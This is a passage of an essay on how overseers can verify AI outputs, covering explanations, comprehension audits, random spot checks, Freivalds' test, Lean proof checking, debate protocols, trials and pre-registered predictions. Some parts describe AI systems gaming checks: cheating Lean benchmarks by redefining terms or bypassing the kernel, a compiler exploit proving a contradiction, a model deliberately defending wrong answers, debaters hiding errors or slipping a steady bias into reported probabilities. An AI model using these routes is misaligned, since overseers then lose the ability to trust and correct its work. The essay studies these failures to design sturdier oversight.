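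In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to judge factual claims. Some saw a language model's verdict with an explanation, and others saw passages from a search. Both groups were about equally accurate overall, and those who read explanations were faster. But when the model was wrong, its explanation led many people to accept the wrong verdict. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this problem, much as explaining the opposite result did in Anderson and Sechler's experiments. Still, people who saw both sides were not significantly more accurate than those who saw search passages.

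An explanation can improve people's decisions overall while making their approval a weaker sign that a claim is right. This can happen, for example, if a system is right on 75 of 100 claims and an explanation makes people 15 percentage points more likely to accept any claim, right or wrong.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
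| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 72.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance | 1.4 | 1.3 |

People make better decisions in the second column only because the system is usually right. If it were right on 25 of 100 claims, the same explanation would lower their share of correct decisions from 55% to 47.5%.

Explanations worked better for radiologists looking for lung lesions than in the fact-checking study. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system highlighted the areas of an X-ray that had influenced it. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The explanations probably helped more because radiologists could look at the highlighted area and see whether there was a lesion, whereas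 people in the fact-checking study used the language model's explanation in place of evidence.

### Justifying an answer without explaining it

Babic and colleagues propose a position between the two camps. They distinguish the reasons that caused a decision from the reasons that would justify it, and think institutions should ask for the second kind. An appeals court does roughly this when it examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what went on in the judge's mind. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) likewise warns that people may rely too much on an AI system if they mistake a technical account of its output for a person's reasons.

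Suppose an algorithm puts a patient low on a kidney waiting list. Babic and colleagues would have people justify that decision by considering how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether the list treats different groups fairly. They doubt that AI systems should produce such justifications, because they think humans are responsible for deciding which moral principles to apply. They also require the system to be reliable.

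Checking the argument in an explanation works well for decisions about what is fair, and it can work for factual claims too. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model found the result another way and wrote the proof afterwards. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful if it contains an argument the overseer can check.

But the comparison with appeals is limited, because an appeals court normally accepts the facts established at trial, where both sides could challenge the evidence. If an AI system supplies both the facts and the argument, nobody has challenged those facts, and a sound argument from invented data would pass. Babic and colleagues also mention an exception for judges who take bribes, whose real motives would matter. The equivalent for an AI system is a suspicion that it has shaped its answer to win approval, which gives the overseer good reason to ask how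 it selected its evidence.

### Testing whether people understand

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed testing overseers' understanding directly. They worry that people at companies developing advanced AI, where AI already writes at least 75% of new code, may approve work they haven't understood.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research or a change to a system and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The team can't use AI during the review. Its members must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it, and know the main findings. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must understand each important part. If the team fails, work on that part stops, along with any release that depends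 on it, until the team corrects the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

For the drug warning, such an audit might ask the hospital's staff which patients the system had compared, what it had adjusted for and what result would have changed their minds. Someone who had merely found the warning plausible would struggle to answer, so the audit tests an explanation better than asking whether people are satisfied with it.

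However, the audits would not make an opaque model transparent. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect teams to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry currently understands. A team could know exactly how it had trained and tested a model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. People can also understand an argument thoroughly and be wrong about its conclusion, as Farr was about cholera. Preparing to explain a result might make them more confident in it, as in the experiments on imagined firefighters. Auditors should therefore also ask for the best case against the result.

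Nobody has yet shown that these audits catch more errors than ordinary review. They would also slow research, although auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If companies applied the standard strictly, they would have to give up some correct results that nobody on their staff could follow, and such results will become more common as AI systems improve.

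## Which checks still work when the system is trying to pass them?

Companies may not have to give up every correct result their staff can't follow. Bounded checks work even if the AI system does everything it can to pass them, because the overseer controls something the system can't predict or change, such as a random choice.

### Random questions about a fixed claim

Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which a person questions a language model about one fixed claim. In each round, the reviewer asks for a detail and checks it against a reliable source, such as the original records. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Each passed check adds evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold chosen in advance. If time runs out first, the reviewer rejects the claim, though nobody has shown it to be false.

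Suppose a false claim passes any one check with probability at most q. The evidence score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. To accept a false claim no more than 5% of the time, a reviewer accepts a claim only once its score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

If the organiser's conference schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check finds the violation with probability 1/20, so q is 0.95. The chance of missing it after n checks is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once, which takes about a third of the work, because random draws can pick the same requirement repeatedly.

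Random checks are more useful when an error has to show up in many places. If the schedule breaks 100 of 1,000 requirements, each draw has a 90% chance of missing the problem (q = 0.9), and 29 draws will find a broken requirement about 95% of the time. But the organiser has to know beforehand that any bad schedule would break at least 100. If a schedule breaks only one requirement, 29 draws will find it about 3% of the time.

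The model can't tailor its answers to this check, because the schedule is already fixed and nobody knows which requirement will come up. An organiser who lets the conversation suggest what to check next loses that protection. Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer pick a requirement at random with a set probability and otherwise follow hunches, but only the random checks count as evidence. This can be very slow. If there are 100 requirements, one check in five is random, and the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly, it would take 1,663 passes to reach the 5% limit.

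The procedure allows for human mistakes by replacing q with

1 − c(1 − q)

where c is the lowest probability that the reviewer does a check correctly. This assumes the worst, that a false claim passes every check the reviewer gets wrong. A second guarantee covers true claims. The chance of accepting one is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the model's chance of answering adequately and the reviewer's chance of checking correctly. If the model always answers adequately and the reviewer is right 99% of the time, the schedule with 20 requirements needs 60 random checks, and a good schedule is sure of only a 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, chance of acceptance. Checking each requirement once raises this to 82%.

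The list of requirements determines the probability q, but the probability c is harder to establish. It has to hold for every answer the model might give, including an accurate one that is confusingly laid out, so a reviewer's average success rate would not be enough. Nobody has yet tested the procedure with people.

Zhang and colleagues reported simulations in which one model defended an answer and another challenged it. The challenger had no prescribed checks or evidence threshold, so the guarantees do not apply, but the results give some idea of what unrestricted questioning can achieve. The table shows how often the challenger accepted the defender's first answer unchanged.

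| Questions | Defender and challenger | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 198 difficult science questions | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 513 harder questions | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

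The ratio of 12 rests on only two accepted wrong answers, and the 0.8 may be due to chance. Still, Haiku's approval was useful on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where an overseer would need it more. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers. Haiku accepted 6% of them, and 9% when Sonnet's instructions mentioned that the challenger was a smaller model. These rates are low, but they cover only two ways of deceiving a challenger, and another might work much better.

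### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

The schedule check is weak because it can miss one error among many correct entries. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a test that avoids this problem for matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a system claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The overseer picks a random list t of zeros and ones, works out A × (B × t) and C × t, and rejects the claim if they differ.

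For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the system gives 13 instead of 12.

| Random list t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

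Any wrong product fails for at least half of the possible lists. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the matching number in t from 0 to 1 changes the two results by different amounts, so they can't agree for both values. A wrong product therefore passes five rounds with fresh lists at most 1 time in 32. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the five rounds take about 15 million steps, compared with a billion for ordinary multiplication.

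Zhang and colleagues calculated how human error would affect this test, using assumed error rates and matrices with 20 rows. Five rounds would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A person who did the whole multiplication once would get it wrong up to 6.2% of the time, which is above a 5% target even though the method is exact. But if the long calculation were only half as taxing as they assumed, it would meet the target too.

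Freivalds' test confirms that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B, but it can't show that A contains the right patient data. Proofs are limited in the same way, because they don't establish that their premises are true.

### What a proof assistant certifies

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks each proof. If the kernel works properly, it won't accept a false theorem, but people still have to make sure that it checked the right thing.

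In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list ways an AI system could cheat. It could prove a theorem that merely resembles the intended one, redefine a term to make the statement trivial, assume the conclusion, or bypass Lean's kernel. To block these tricks, they use a program called Comparator, which compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The overseer then has to trust the kernel, Comparator, and the isolated environment where Comparator runs.

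Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) illustrates why these precautions matter. The security firm found that when a piece of text was requested from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text but its compiled code returned the whole original. This made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows, including Fermat's theorem. The bogus proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiler is correct, not on a flaw in the kernel, and anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen the extra one. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

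Software can't fully settle whether the formal statement means what people intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true because each point can be compared with itself. Software that translates mathematics into Lean can produce either one as readily as the correct version.

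This has already caused confusion about an AI result. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős within hours. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that someone familiar with these problems first had to confirm the formal statement. The proof was valid, but the problem was easier than the one people had in mind. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key condition, so the problem followed from a known result.

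A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement takes much less work, though it still takes an expert. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed every statement that software had translated for the benchmark he made with Adamczewski. Experts also need to check the statements when people prove that software is secure. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the team that verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, had to revise its formal specification extensively before it matched the intended behaviour.

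A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying readable paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot wrote a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

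Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is proved differently. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary theorems go wrong.

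### Letting two systems argue

Most claims are too vague for a proof assistant to check, so some researchers want a second AI system to help find errors. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge.

Suppose one system claims that 300 of 1,024 patients had a long QT interval, and another disputes it. The first has to give a figure for each half of the patients. If the total is wrong, either the two figures don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and the first system has to divide that half again. After ten rounds they disagree about one patient, and the judge needs to read only one electrocardiogram.

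In theory, this lets a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. But one of the debaters has to be honest and able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains how a dishonest debater can make the error too hard to find. It claims that a huge number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be practically impossible.

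In *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and gets a reward proportional to the estimator's error. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is will probably pick a true claim, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator will be off by about one point, so the prover gets very little reward for hiding an error that nobody can find.

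Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answer to each smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims hardly affect the conclusion. Second, an estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable.

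The stability condition rules out some good arguments. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, serious flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies would not reverse the balance, so the argument is fairly stable. A proof with 100 essential steps is unstable, because an estimator who gives each step an independent 99% chance of being correct gives the conclusion only a 37% chance, even if every step is correct. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it could exclude the long, intricate results that people most need help with.

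Even then, the guarantee is an average over many questions. It describes what training under these rules would reward if the training works as the theory assumes and the underlying human judgements are correct. It doesn't limit the chance that a particular false warning about two drugs is accepted.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need for an honest debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single untrusted system and require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small share of the human judgements or database answers it uses is wrong. A false output then requires many false answers, and an overseer can find one by sampling, as with the schedule that breaks 100 requirements. (They also cover the case where the answers follow a simple mathematical formula.) Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight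 via Rewinding*, make this approach more efficient by restoring the system to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adjust an answer to fit the others.

In an experiment with an image classifier, the overseer checked about 76 answers, while the largest computation used 67 million, and the chance of accepting a false output was at most about one in a trillion. The protection disappears if the system can store information somewhere the overseer doesn't reset. It also covers only whether the system carried out a specified computation correctly, so a computation that was flawed to begin with can still pass.

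### Debate in front of real judges

Experiments on debate have been less impressive than the theory. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy showed no clear change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

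This is a real advantage for debate, but 57.6% is still not far above guessing. If judges err equally often in both directions, they are about 1.4 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. In groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

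Debate seems to help most when the debaters have something the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat direct answers when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that some comparisons may overstate debate's advantage, because the single adviser it is compared with often has to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round of rebuttal during training improved accuracy with a weak judge but gave no advantage in early tests with a stronger one.

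An overseer can also reach a correct verdict and still be misled about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A system can win honestly while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the drug case, a system could correctly establish that the combination is dangerous but choose its evidence to make the hospital suspicious of lansoprazole on its own as well.

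Holland and colleagues prove that when a system reports a probability at each step of a debate, it can shift every report slightly in one direction without any single report being wrong enough to lose the debate. Over many rounds, the shifts add up to a clear message about something other than the question. The researchers propose also letting the opponent challenge the average of recent reports. Averaging over 100 rounds would expose shifts about ten times smaller than challenging a single report would, but it would give the judge more work. This check works against a steady bias in the numbers, but it wouldn't necessarily detect a system that selectively chooses which true facts to present.

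### Experiments on claims about the world

A randomised trial comes closest to a bounded check when nobody has evidence of how patients respond to two drugs taken together, because no proof or debate can supply that evidence. The hospital would randomly give patients on ceftriaxone either lansoprazole or another heartburn medicine, so the AI system couldn't influence who received which. The hospital would set its statistical test so that a harmless pair had at most a 5% chance of looking dangerous. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. For a pair with a 1% prior chance of being dangerous, one positive trial would raise that chance to 14%, and a second would raise it to 72%.

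Such trials can require many patients and put some of them at risk. If dangerous heart rhythms or cardiac arrests affected 1.5% of patients on the other medicine and 3.2% of those on lansoprazole, a difference like the one in Ontario, the hospital would need roughly 1,000 patients in each group. It would also expose half of them to a combination it already suspects is dangerous, when safer alternatives exist. A trial that measured only the QT interval could be much smaller, but its result could be a poor guide to how many patients come to harm, as oestrogen's effect on cholesterol was.

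The 5% limit applies only to false alarms caused by chance, and only if the trial goes as planned. It no longer holds if many patients drop out, or if doctors who know which medicine a patient received look harder for problems. Selective publication can also defeat it. If a company ran 20 trials of harmless pairs and published only the most alarming, there would be a 64% chance that it had at least one false alarm to publish.

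### Predictions fixed in advance

To prevent this kind of selection, the overseer can have people write down what they will test, and how, before they see any results. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for mathematics because companies announce the problems their systems solve and rarely mention the failures. They chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The low budget and the need to write every proof in Lean may understate what these systems can do, but readers know how many attempts failed.

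An overseer could test the drug system in a similar way, by asking it for 20 yes-or-no predictions about patient records that nobody has collected yet. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a system that is only guessing has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Using future records also ensures that the system didn't see the answers in training. If the hospital collects these records anyway, the main drawback is the wait.

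The 2% figure applies only to a system that is guessing. A system that had learned only that very ill patients tend to have disturbed heart rhythms might also get 15 right. The overseer should therefore test predictions on which this rival explanation would give a different answer, for instance that equally ill patients taking lansoprazole and cefuroxime will have normal QT intervals. The overseer should choose these predictions, because the system could pick easy ones.

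### Tracked outcomes

When a system makes the same sort of claim thousands of times, the overseer can investigate a random sample. If a hospital investigated 300 randomly chosen warnings and found them all correct, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's warnings were wrong. If it investigated only 30 and found them all correct, that upper limit would be about 10%.

This bound is weaker than the one for the schedule, a point Zhang and colleagues make about methods that depend on reference data. It limits the average error rate on cases like those in the sample, whereas the schedule check limits the chance of accepting any given false claim. If the system behaves differently when the stakes are high, a sample of routine warnings won't reveal it.

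Acting on a warning also makes it harder to check whether the warning was right. If doctors switch the patient to another medicine, nobody learns what would have happened on the first one. If they order extra electrocardiograms for flagged patients, they'll find more abnormal results in that group even if the warnings are worthless. The hospital could avoid this second problem by giving the same tests to a random sample of patients with no warning, but that costs money and most of the tests would find nothing.

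### A second system built by someone else

A hospital could also use an independently built system to analyse the same drug pair. This is usually cheaper than a trial and much faster than waiting for outcomes. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes.

The hospital can measure how much the two systems' errors overlap by testing both on pairs it knows are harmless. Suppose each system correctly flags 90% of dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both should flag only about one of the harmless pairs, and a second warning has a likelihood ratio of 9. If both flag the same eight harmless pairs, the second system flags 80% of the harmless pairs that the first one flags, and the second warning's likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

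Even a low overlap is no guarantee for obscure pairs, because both systems may depend on the same few reports. The second system should at least receive the patient records without the first system's answer or choice of analysis. It will still repeat any error in the records, so the hospital would learn more from a system that used another hospital's data.
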